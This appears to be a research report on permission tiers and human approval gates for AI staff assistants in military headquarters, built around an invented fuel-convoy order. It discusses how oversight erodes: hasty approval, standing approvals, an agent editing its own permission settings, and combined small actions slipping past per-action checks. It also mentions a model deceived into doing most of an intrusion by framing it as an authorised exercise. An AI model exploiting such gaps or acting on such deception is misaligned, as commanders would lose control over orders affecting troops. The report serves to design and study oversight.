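# Graduated permission tiers for AI assistants in military headquarters

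## What a staff assistant may do: read, draft, stage or send

Graduated permission tiers limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do by itself inside the computer systems of a military headquarters. A headquarters staff consists of officers and specialists who help a commander plan operations, write orders and follow events. A staff assistant is an AI system, built on a language model, that helps the staff and can call software tools. Each tier sets which actions the assistant may take without further permission. At the lowest tier it may look things up, and at the highest it may send an order to troops. Such limits are fairly easy to design, but it is harder to say whether they hold, because operational tempo, the rate at which a force must make and carry out decisions, can be too fast for reviewers to keep up with the assistant's work.

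### What a staff produces, and how a language model acts on it

The most routine product of a staff is the running estimate, each section's continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support the next one. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues list its contents in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO) from the U.S. Army's lessons-learned centre: facts, assumptions, the location and strength of friendly units, enemy activity, civil considerations, and conclusions with recommendations. They complain that staffs tend to stop at the facts. For example, a section reports how much fuel is left but leaves the commander to work out alone what that means for tomorrow's attack. Much of the appeal of a staff assistant is that it could help fill this gap.

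Staffs use estimates to make plans, which then become orders. In the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a warning order tells units early what is coming, an operation order gives the full plan, and a fragmentary order (FRAGORD) changes an order already in force. Before an order goes out, the staff checks that its parts agree with each other and with the orders of higher and neighbouring commanders. The commander or a delegate approves the order, and the staff sends it. The receiving units acknowledge it at once and usually give a confirmation brief, in which they explain their tasks back to the commander. Staffs also send many plain messages and requests, such as for a drone to watch a road, for ammunition or for artillery fire. Unlike estimates, which inform people inside the headquarters, orders, requests and messages change what people outside it do.

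A language model alone only produces text, and it acts through tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes tools as functions that an AI agent can call to pull information from an outside source or push information to one. A call consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The arguments might be "fuel status" and the name of a battalion for a search tool, and would be the text, the recipients and the time of effect for a tool that issues orders. The model writes the call, and ordinary software around it runs the function or blocks it.

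Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide an agentic AI system into an operator interface, a control loop that sequences calls to the model and splits up tasks, the model, its memory and data, and the tools. The division is generic, and they do not claim that a fielded system will follow it. It does show that a permission tier can be enforced most securely between the model and the tools. An assistant instructed not to send orders may still write a call to send one, but the call will have no effect if the software provides no tool for sending.

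### Four tiers

The tiers differ in what happens in the official system, meaning the software that holds the orders, requests and messages on which units act.

| Tier | What changes in the official system | Who makes the change | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing; the assistant searches and summarises records | A staff member, who may use the summary | There is no change to undo, but leaked information stays leaked |
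| Draft | Nothing; a document appears in the assistant's own workspace | A staff member, who moves the content across | Everything, by deleting the draft |
| Staging | A completed order, request or message waits there without effect | The assistant fills it in; a person puts it into effect | Everything until approval; after that, the same as at the sending tier |
| Sending | The order, request or message takes effect | The assistant | The record, through a correcting order, but not what units have already done |

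The read tier is safer than the others but not harmless. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) separates read permissions from write permissions because reading mainly creates a risk that information leaks, while writing creates risks of persistence and impersonation. Both kinds of risk exist in a headquarters. An assistant with access to every record can combine in one summary information that the staff keeps separate, and an assistant that can write can produce an order that carries a commander's authority though no commander decided on it.

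Civilian designers also draw the line that separates the draft tier from the staging tier. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, lets tools that work wholly inside the agent's own environment run without the user's consent, but requires consent each time a tool reaches outside it. This split is practical as well as protective, because asking about every call would make the agent unusable.

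A draft and a staged order can look identical on a screen, but they leave a staff member with different work. The staff member has to enter a draft's text, recipients and timings again in the official system, whereas a staged order is already there and needs only one click. That click is the approval gate, the point at which software waits for a person's decision before an action takes effect. Re-entry is slow and can introduce typing errors, but it makes somebody handle each part of the order. The U.S. Army guide warns planners that making a product twice, once for planning and once for publication, usually takes more time than they have. The same lack of time pushes a headquarters from drafting towards staging. If staff members paste the whole draft across, the draft tier loses most of its extra protection.

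In some software, a single setting separates the staging tier from the sending tier. Palantir, an American company whose software the U.S. military uses, lets builders give a language model an "Action" tool that edits records. According to Palantir's *Tools*, the builder can configure it to run automatically or only after the user confirms. A reply to AryanThadani02 in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a thread on the company's forum, explains that on "Manual" the agent fills in the fields and the user may correct them before confirming, while on "Automatic" the agent applies the change itself. For a related kind of tool, Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Agent Studio* describes automatic running as off by default, with the user choosing to approve or reject. These pages document the general product, not any headquarters' configuration of it.

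*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a "notify" level for medium-risk actions, at which the user sees a notice and has a short time, such as thirty seconds, to cancel. By the definitions above, this is the sending tier with a delay, since the action takes effect unless a person intervenes. *CAGE-1* (2026), a set of readiness levels for business agents, comes closer to the four tiers. Its "assisted" agent retrieves and summarises, its "supervised" agent prepares actions for approval, and its "controlled" agent executes limited actions within defined authority. It has no separate level for drafting, which matters more in a headquarters than in an office because moving a text into the order system gives it force.

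Proposals for the sending tier usually give the assistant scoped write access, which lets it change only named kinds of records within stated limits on content, recipient, quantity and time.

### A supply convoy changes route

In an invented case, a brigade's order for the night sends twelve fuel trucks at 2100 along Route Amber, from the brigade's support area to the supply company behind a tank battalion. At 1800 engineers report that a bridge on Amber can no longer bear loaded fuel trucks. Route Cedar is open but longer, so the trucks must leave at 2000. Cedar also crosses ground held by a cavalry squadron, whose sentries need to know that a column of vehicles will arrive in the dark. The FRAGORD fits on half a page and gives the new route, the new departure time and a list of units to inform. The assistant gets the route and time right but leaves the squadron off the list.

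Because the change leaves the commander's concept for the operation intact, it is an execution decision under the U.S. Army guide. A commander may delegate such decisions to a deputy, chief of staff, executive officer or operations officer. Here the operations officer holds that authority.

At the read tier, the logistics officer asks which routes are open, and the assistant returns a summary of Cedar that leaves the squadron out of the units along it. People still choose the route, work out the timing, write the order, pick the recipients, check the result against the original order, approve it and send it. Whoever plots Cedar on the map will probably notice that it crosses the squadron's ground.

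At the draft tier, the assistant also writes the half page. A staff member reads it, opens the order system, enters the change and selects each recipient from a list by hand, which is a natural time to ask who else is on that road. People still do the consistency check, approval and release.

At the staging tier, the assistant completes the form and selects the recipients, and the operations officer releases the order by pressing "approve". If the list omits someone who should receive the order, the route, time and listed addressees can still all be correct, and only a person who compares the list with the map will find the omission. The headquarters can still require a second officer to make that comparison before the form reaches the approver, but the software no longer forces anyone to work on the content.

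At the sending tier, the assistant sends the order at 1804. No human step remains inside the headquarters, so the error can surface only among the units. The support battalion acknowledges the order and may ask in its confirmation brief whether the squadron knows. The squadron cannot query an order it never received. A second FRAGORD can warn the sentries or turn the trucks round if somebody notices the error before the trucks reach the sentries.

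Acknowledgements and confirmation briefs are the last safeguard at all four tiers, but they are weakest when the staff is very busy. For changes during an operation, the Army guide has leaders verify that subordinates understand critical tasks "if time permits".

### Capability and permission

Nothing in the convoy case depends on how good the assistant is. A model that could plan the whole night's resupply might still have only a search tool, and a crude program might send a weather report to every unit each hour. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at ExxonMobil, keep the two matters on separate scales. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, records what a system can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, records what the organisation lets it do:

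- A1: the agent carries out a single bounded task each time a person calls it.
- A2: the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent carries out multi-step tasks under supervision.
- A4: people set goals and constraints, and do not approve single steps.
- A5: people set policies, and the agent decides and acts within them.

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level allowed. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. A system too risky even for A1 goes back for redesign.

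Two of the company's own systems illustrate the method. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers rated it C4 but hold it at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who must review some 20,000 field reports a year. It reached C3 but stays at A2, where it may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be removed from the well once a crew has installed it. Both decisions depended on whether people could verify the system's output and reverse its actions. These are one company's choices, and Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their framework to future work. The cases therefore show that the separation is workable, but not that it prevents harm.

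Both tests apply to a staff assistant, but in a headquarters, whether an action can be reversed depends on how much time has passed. The brigade can recall the convoy order without disruption until 2000, with some disruption until the trucks reach the squadron's ground, and not at all after a sentry has opened fire. A request for artillery fire may become irreversible within minutes. It would therefore make sense for one assistant to hold different tiers for different products at the same time, sending routine fuel reports but only staging orders.

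The ExxonMobil scale cannot replace the four tiers because its level A3 includes both staging and sending, and the boundary between those two matters most. A3 covers actions that a person approves, which is staging, but also actions without explicit approval if they are reversible or come with some means of limiting the damage, which is sending. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the two. Its level A2 requires human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation before any consequential action, and its A3 allows autonomous execution within a bounded authority. It then adds a level, which the four tiers lack, at which an agent may pass some of its authority to other agents.

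### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and tasks with the agent. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

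These five roles do not match the four tiers well, and the "approver" is not equivalent to the person at the staging tier. At that tier every order, request and message waits for a person, however trivial it is. Feng and colleagues' approver sees only a selection, and they list as an open problem how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the approval gate is built into the order system, the agent does not make that judgement.

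Other pairings of tier and user role also look odd. An assistant that reads reports all night and compiles a summary, with no means for anyone to steer it, never leaves the read tier, even though its user is an observer. When an officer dictates a message and tells the assistant to send it, the assistant is at the sending tier, even though the officer is an operator in full charge of the work. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, whereas only a person can open the gate at the staging tier.

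Feng and colleagues distinguish agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has, from autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to work without its user. Moving from reading to drafting to staging mostly gives the assistant more tools, and so more agency. Sending adds autonomy, because the user is no longer involved in the last step. In the ExxonMobil scheme, Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on permission, whereas Feng and colleagues would let a weak agent run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task. The second view seems more sensible for routine headquarters reports, provided that the limits on content and recipients are tight.

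Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. This bears directly on the staging tier.

### How a limit weakens

Erosion is the weakening of a limit in practice, and it takes three forms: hasty review, standing approval and formal promotion.

Review can become hasty without any change to the permission settings. Orders still wait for a person's approval, but that person clicks without reading properly. Richard and colleagues sketch how this would happen with a system that continually proposes new tasks for units across a theatre. The number of proposals each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers there are, so officers have the least time to intervene when tempo is highest. Approval becomes routine, and once officers approve almost everything,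 the system in effect makes the decisions. The scenario is illustrative, but it is consistent with the human-factors research they review, which finds that people watch automation less closely as it becomes more reliable and are then less ready when it fails. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. That would help, though a high approval rate is ambiguous by itself, since it could also mean that the assistant's proposals are good.

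A standing approval covers a whole class of actions in advance, so the assistant no longer waits for approval of each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that software could learn such approvals from behaviour, for example by automatically approving web searches for a user who has always approved them. In the brigade, the operations officer might rule at midnight that route changes that add less than an hour need no further click. The assistant would then be sending that class of order while nominally remaining at the staging tier. Such a rule can be reasonable, and in operation it may look just like scoped write access. But somebody sets the limits of scoped write access beforehand, whereas a tired officer, or a program counting clicks, may create a standing approval in the middle of the work.

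Designers can prevent an assistant from taking some actions without a person's approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a deployed system for scientific computing, the user must always approve a workflow before the agent submits it, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The agent must also ask before it writes outside the user's project folders, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings without approval. A mistaken order does far more harm than a mistaken computing job, so a headquarters has more reason to adopt both rules.

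Formal promotion moves the assistant to a higher tier by an explicit decision. Zheng and colleagues regard this as normal management. An organisation may start a capable system on advice only, improve its means of reversing errors, advance the system to supervised action, and move it back if conditions change. With formal promotion, unlike hasty review, it is at least clear who gave the assistant more authority and when. But the people making that decision need evidence, and the most readily available is the log of past approvals. If officers have been approving orders without reading them, the log will show months of orders with no faults found, and the assistant will look reliable.

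## Published proposals for setting an assistant's permissions

U.S. policy gives little guidance on what an assistant's permissions should depend on. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. But it excludes systems that are not weapons, as Nichols points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), so it doesn't cover an assistant that reroutes fuel trucks. Officers, academics and a company that sells AI agents to the Pentagon have published their own rules. Some tie permission to the kind of work or the level of command, others to what an action affects or what the commander wants. None of these authors reports a trial of the rules in a working headquarters.

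### Permission by type of employment

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, set out permissions for AI agents in Brazil's navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent takes a request from a commander or staff officer, splits it up and passes the parts to specialised agents, each with its own restricted tools and data. What the agents may do depends on the type of employment:

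- Administrative: the agents may query and combine non-sensitive records on supply, finance and maintenance with some freedom. They may produce only reports and analyses, and nothing they do automatically may directly affect an operational system.
- Strategic: they may read consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data, and write analyses and scenarios. General officers and the defence ministry take the decisions.
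- Operational: they may read command-and-control data for a whole theatre, connect reports from different sources and propose courses of action, which the operational commander must approve.
- Tactical: they may read live sensor data from one platform or unit, but may only raise alerts and make suggestions. A person directly controls anything that affects a weapon.

A recommendation that could affect an operational or weapon system must also pass a mandatory approval gate before it has any effect.

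The levels differ much more in what the agents may see than in what they may do. None clearly reaches the sending tier, though the tactical alert might. Braga and colleagues do not say whether the alert appears only on the screen of the operator using the agent, which would make it a kind of summary, or goes straight to other units, which would make it a message that nobody approved.

Ordinary staff work does not fit neatly into these types. The brigade's convoy order looks administrative because it draws on supply records, but it changes an order in force and brings trucks up to armed sentries in the dark. If the headquarters classifies convoys as administrative, the assistant may write a report about Route Cedar but may not prepare the order. Supply data can also be sensitive in wartime, since a record of where fuel is going can show where the next attack will start.

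Braga and colleagues have not built the system, but they propose to evaluate a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. Two of their measures concern the approval gate: the override rate, or how often people overrule the agents, and the time to approval. These measures are most useful together. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, but if officers also approve half-page orders in three seconds, carelessness is the more likely explanation. Unfortunately, the proposal groups both measures under the cost of human oversight, which gives a headquarters a reason to lower them. Its measure of speed stops when the agents produce an option, so an hour in the approver's queue would not reduce the reported gain.

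### Function, echelon and consequence

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a short paper on doctrine, proposes three "authority models" for agents: advise, recommend and orchestrate. The choice of model would depend on the function, the level of command and the consequence of the action. Planning, logistics, battle management and combining surveillance data could take on more machine support sooner. Lethal, politically sensitive or escalatory functions would require more human judgment and legal assurance.

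Scale AI has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its earlier white paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), describes two agent systems the company is developing for the Pentagon, one for planning and one for alerts, and urges the government to turn successful prototypes into permanently funded programmes. In *Agentic Warfare*, the June post on the company's blog that introduced the doctrine paper, Tadross and Jonker (2026) called on the Pentagon to adopt agents faster.

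The doctrine paper does not define "advise", "recommend" or "orchestrate". Presumably an advising agent supplies information, a recommending agent proposes a particular action, and an orchestrating agent directs other agents or systems. If so, the line between staging and sending falls somewhere inside "orchestrate" or just below it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a civilian scheme, is more exact. It sets separately what an agent may take part in and how independently it may act, and it allows limits even on an agent that can only make proposals. A headquarters could use such a limit to stop an advising assistant from overwhelming the approver with requests. Battle management is also an odd entry on the list of functions ready for more automation, because directing forces during a fight easily includes lethal decisions.

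Scale AI's white paper would allow high autonomy where effects are time-critical, tightly bounded or largely reversible. It would probably keep direct human decisions for targeting individuals, urban operations and strategic escalation, even if that slowed operations. Any one of the three conditions for high autonomy would be enough, which is a problem because tight bounds and reversibility make an action safer to delegate, whereas time pressure only makes the delay from review more harmful. An urgent request for artillery fire, for example, is time-critical, but its effects are soon irreversible. The company's examples of time-critical work are defences against missiles and drone swarms, which must engage threats faster than any person could, and few orders from a headquarters are like that.

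The white paper's most useful evidence comes from a much simpler system, software that spots intruders on camera feeds, which the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tried out in 2020. In bright daylight and full darkness the software did as well as human operators or better, but at dawn and dusk it was of little use. The centre's instructions therefore let bases halve their security staff in good conditions, but called for maximum staffing, or even switching the software off, at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather. The instructions matched reliance on the software to its measured performance, and guards could tell from the sky which rule applied. Headquarters staff would find it harder to recognise when an assistant is likely to err, because no visible sign marks the orders it is likely to get wrong.

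*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), written by Annett and Giordano at the U.S. National Defense University, contains a similar gradient. They propose varying autonomy with the phase of the mission, the complexity of the operation and the ethical stakes. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies sensor data would get more latitude, while designating or engaging a target would require immediate human evaluation and approval. They insist on assigning autonomy to particular functions rather than to a whole system, which fits an assistant that holds different tiers for different products. They acknowledge that approval takes time but accept the delay because they believe only people can weigh collateral risk and judge whether an attack is proportionate.

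### What an action touches, and what several actions add up to

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli begins with weapons and cyber tools that can finish an action before anyone intervenes. He argues that if people merely watch such a system, in practice it acts without authority. He wants designers to build three properties into these systems.

Oktenli proposes a check outside the model, at the point where an action would take effect. His example is an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. The same deception can defeat a safeguard inside the model. Oktenli also proposes that the system pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive within a set time. The authority required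 would depend on what the action affects. A system might collect more sensor data by itself, but a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it attacks) would need a person's explicit permission near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also refer decisions to a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy. Oktenli may have a financial stake in this kind of mechanism, since *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, his description of his own project, lists four U.S. provisional patents.

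He wrote with weapons in mind, and the rule about what an action affects is harder to apply to paperwork. The convoy order affects twelve trucks and the sentries of a cavalry squadron. A check that classed the order by its addressees would miss the sentries, because the assistant left the squadron off the address list. To find them, the check would have to compare the route with the map.

Oktenli's warning about accumulation, however, applies directly to a headquarters. Suppose an assistant at the sending tier makes three small changes in one evening. It delays a drone's surveillance of a road by half an hour so the drone can recharge, moves a supply convoy forward to avoid a traffic jam, and lends the convoy's escort to a unit that has asked for help. Each change is within its limits and has a sensible reason, so a check on single actions would pass all three, even though together they send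 unescorted trucks down a road that nobody is watching.

None of Oktenli's three properties clearly solves this. The outside check and the pause both apply to one action at a time, and so does the rule about what the action touches. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a governance framework for military agents, offers something closer to a remedy, an "irreversibility budget". Each tool call *a* gets a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the software keeps a running total:

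I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. If the three changes above scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the budget were 0.4, the third would take the total to 0.5 and trigger the stop. By then the escort would already have its new task. Sahoo therefore also requires agents to present their planned calls with the expected total. This would reveal the overrun beforehand if all three changes belonged to one plan, but not if they answered three separate requests.

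Another weakness of the budget is that it adds up scores without recognising combinations. Twenty weather reports at 0.02 each would exhaust it, just as the three changes would. The budget usefully limits how much an assistant can do between human checks, but somebody still has to notice that the escort and the drone were protecting the same road.

### Choices that come before the approval gate

Much of a decision may already be made by the time a proposal reaches the approver. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how an officer can gradually shift from deciding to supervising. At first the software gathers data and the officer decides. Later the software also ranks the options and filters the information before the officer sees either. The officer keeps the formal authority but has less time and fewer options. For instance, the form for approving the convoy order shows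 the operations officer one route and one list of recipients, but not the routes the assistant rejected.

In the second part of the essay, Annett and Giordano divide autonomy into five levels and match each with the human effort it demands. People must actively check the output of an assistive system and question the assumptions of an advisory one. Supervisory autonomy, where the system carries out limited tasks, requires fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews. At the two highest levels, human control moves almost entirely into design, testing and doctrine. Annett and Giordano also propose mandatory checkpoints wherever an operation crosses a defined threshold of escalation. High-risk situations would call for deeper human involvement, and time-sensitive ones could use more autonomy with safeguards. They do not say which consideration takes priority when a situation is both, such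 as an urgent strike.

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, published in November 2025, Annett and Giordano (2025) rejected the commercial idea of agents as the main drivers of a process and called unplanned behaviour by such agents "insubordination by algorithm". Six months later, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argued that final human approval comes too late to provide control, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. They also argued that requiring approval of every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They now want programmers to build the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weights.

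Annett and Giordano express this mathematically by treating an agent's behaviour as a spectrum A(f), in which low frequencies stand for lasting matters such as intent and policy, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) preserves the low frequencies and damps or amplifies the high ones according to context, to produce the governed behaviour S(f). So far this is more an analogy than a method, because they give no way to measure the "frequency" of a decision about fuel trucks. They also use S inconsistently, for behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. Their account of the problem is much stronger than their solution. A headquarters could address the problem more simply by making the assistant show the rejected routes, and the units along each, next to the approve button.

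### The case for wider delegation

Some writers think that present military staffs decide too slowly, which can lose battles. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the staff system inherited from Napoleon's time cannot keep up with an enemy who uses AI agents, which could cut some decisions from days to minutes. They also argue that a large headquarters in one place is an easy target, and that Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse U.S. decision-making with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes.

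Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three smaller staffs, which differ in where people review the agents' work:

- In the Networked Staff, each section has its own agent, and human experts review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander. The authors accept that this check could slow the flow of information.
- In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents each produce a whole plan. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses.
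- In the Adaptive Staff, officers work through a planning agent, and other agents keep adjusting its plans as readiness, supplies and estimates of the enemy change.

The Adaptive Staff scored best, with a mean of 4.39 against 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced the scores by assessing written descriptions of the staffs against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air strike, and a landing. About ten experienced officers discussed the output at each of three workshops. Jensen writes in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) that the Adaptive Staff outperformed the alternatives in each case, but according to the report, Claude strongly favoured the Relational Staff against a landing. The scores measure which description the three chatbots preferred, not whether any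 of the designs would beat an existing staff, and the authors call the results illustrative. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, the team used Scale AI's software, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

In all three of the report's designs, the agents produce analysis and options and people decide, so even taken at face value, the report does not support the sending tier. Most of the promised speed comes from faster reading and drafting. Jensen and Strohmeyer also see a use for slowness early in a blockade, when a cautious officer may prevent escalation, as Soviet submarine commanders did during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

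Nichols, a major and cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates and direct them by intent, stating the purpose and limits of a mission but leaving the method open. The commander would write the abort criteria, acceptable risk and escalation thresholds into the order, and the agents would work out the steps. Agents would first have to qualify for each task. Nichols cites results from the evaluation group METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. These results are a good argument for narrow permissions even if agents are not treated as subordinates, because general ability is a poor guide to whether an assistant will get a list of recipients right.

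His practical experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware. He admits that their failures cost only his own money and that nobody audits him. For the Pentagon, he proposes year-long pilots in which about six officers each lead a unit made up of agents and only ten people. The ten would include a lawyer, who sets boundaries before each mission, and a technical officer, who certifies the models. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would keep records of every mission order, agent tasking and human intervention, and the Pentagon would count the taskings that no person wrote. These records would provide evidence on delegation, which all these proposals lack.

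Nichols acknowledges two drawbacks. An agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind in law, so the commander who fielded it bears the whole burden of its failures. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so while one tired officer may forget the cavalry squadron one night, a flaw in the model may lead every brigade's assistant to leave out the same kind of unit.

### When the approver is late or cut off

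The proposals diverge most sharply when nobody answers the request for approval.

| Proposal | What permission depends on | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Braga and colleagues | Type of employment | The proposal waits; no time limit or substitute |
| Scale AI | Function, echelon and consequence | "Fallback modes", which the company does not define |
| Oktenli | What the action touches and how far the inputs can be trusted | High-stakes actions abort after a set time |
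| Sahoo | The remaining budget and the measured quality of human control | Reversible actions only, and eventually none |
| Annett and Giordano | Mission and risk | No rule for a missed checkpoint; their later model relies on intent built in beforehand |
| Nichols | Intent and tested qualifications | The agent carries on within the intent |
| Jensen and Strohmeyer | The design of the staff | Officers take over from the agents or replace a lost colleague |

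Suppose the assistant stages the convoy order at 1804, with the trucks due to leave by Route Cedar at 2000, while the operations officer is busy with an attack elsewhere. Under the Brazilian design, the order waits until the officer clears the queue. If that happens at 2010, the order takes effect with a departure time that has already passed. A gate without a time limit can therefore release an order that has become wrong since the assistant wrote it.

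Oktenli's pause avoids this. With a thirty-minute window, the software would abandon the order at 1834. For a strike that is usually safer, since the target survives and the commander can decide again. In the convoy case, however, the trucks would still leave at 2100, under an earlier order, for a bridge that cannot carry them. Doing nothing is rarely safe in a headquarters, because earlier orders are usually already being carried out. The time limit would still help if the software announced that it had expired, because somebody would then have 86 minutes to find another officer with delegated authority. But Braga and colleagues name only the operational commander as the approver at their operational level, and Oktenli does not say who should receive a request that the first person misses.

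Sahoo gives the most explicit rule for lost contact. If a scheduled check-in fails, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact returns. At 1804 the change of route is reversible, so an assistant with sending permission could issue it. But an order is reversible only if somebody can reverse it, and the person who would do so is out of contact. Sahoo's formulas tighten the limit as the silence continues. They set the overall score for the quality of human control equal to the lowest of six measures, one of which falls steadily with the time since the last check-in. If the longest tolerated silence is an hour, the overall score drops below 0.4 after 36 minutes, and every action then needs explicit authorisation. After 48 minutes it drops below 0.2, and the agent may do nothing by itself. That is prudent for the surveillance drones in Sahoo's worked example, but a headquarters under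 jamming would lose its assistant just when it could reach the fewest people.

Nichols would accept the opposite risk. His agents must be able to carry out the commander's intent when cut off, and he wants them to run on hardware that the unit controls, so that a broken link to a distant data centre does not stop them. In the convoy case, the trucks would leave on time by a sound road, but the sentries would still not know that they were coming. The assistant would know from the commander's intent that the tank battalion needs fuel by morning, but not whom else to notify. Annett and Giordano's later model has the same problem, and a commander who is out of contact also cannot update intent that programmers have already encoded.

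Scale AI wrote in its January 2026 white paper that systems may need full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy jams communications. Its June doctrine paper instead recommended narrower tools and clear fallback modes for such conditions, and reserved the richer uses of agents for connected headquarters. Full autonomy may suit a drone that has flown out of radio range, but the June approach is better for a staff assistant, because an assistant that has lost contact with its commander has probably also lost the reports it would base its orders on.

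Jensen and Strohmeyer rely on a few officers trained as switchers. They expect China to jam, blackmail or assassinate these officers, and the Relational Staff survives only if the force can quickly replace them. Replacing an officer does not ensure that the new one is in charge, though. An article on the Australian Army's site The Cove describes a hypothetical agent that may only advise and has trained beside one battlegroup commander for years. When the commander dies in action, the successor instinctively defers to the agent, which then effectively commands the battlegroup although its permissions have not changed.

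Another article from the Modern War Institute warns that when contact returns, software should not restore full permission as soon as one indicator turns from red to green, because a link may return for only a few seconds and an enemy can manipulate the recovery. An assistant that regained its sending permission at 2010 could issue every order it had prepared during the silence, including an outdated one for the fuel trucks to leave at 2000.

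## Write access to planning, tasking and messaging systems

Switching a whole tier on or off is a crude way to control an assistant, because the same setting applies to weather reports and attack orders. Scoped write access sets separate limits for each kind of operation. Most designs for it come from civilian computing, where the typical action is a payment or an email. The mechanisms should transfer well to a headquarters, since an order in an order system is also a form with fields. The test results are less applicable, because no one has run the tests in a headquarters or with tired officers as approvers.

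### The assistant's own account

The easiest way to connect an assistant is to let it use the account of whoever is logged in. In the convoy case, the operations officer's account can release orders, so the assistant could release them too, even if the officer had only asked it to summarise the evening's messages. The log would record the assistant's actions under the officer's name, so an investigator could not tell the officer's decisions from the assistant's errors.

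Giving the assistant a powerful account of its own creates the reverse problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no right to open the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work, so it fetches the figures. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy". If R is the set of permitted pairs of account and resource, the failure occurs when

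(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

An assistant with access to a brigade's plans could reveal where tomorrow's attack will start when a clerk asks why so much fuel is moving north. Software can prevent this by permitting a call only if both the user's rights and the assistant's own permissions cover it. The same rule stops the assistant from releasing orders just because the officer using it has the right to do so.

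Official guidance supports separate accounts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. It says operators should keep a registry of agents and refuse any agent or key not listed in it. It also advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out most of the staff work discussed here, although the introduction acknowledges that agents already operate in the defence sector.

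The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to help access systems tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and log its actions under its own identity. They also asked the public how to grant an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and whether a user who may see certain records may also see what an agent concludes by combining them. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session, Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, but its proposed use cases are office work, cybersecurity and software development, so a headquarters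 would have to adapt the guide.

The Pentagon has been laying some of the groundwork for its human users. Arrington testified to the House Armed Services Committee that every Defense Department system had to join an identity provider, a service that verifies who is logging in, by the last quarter of fiscal year 2026, and that automatic account creation was to follow a year later. This would make it easier to give an assistant an account and later withdraw it, but it does not by itself require anyone to do so.

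### Limits on each operation

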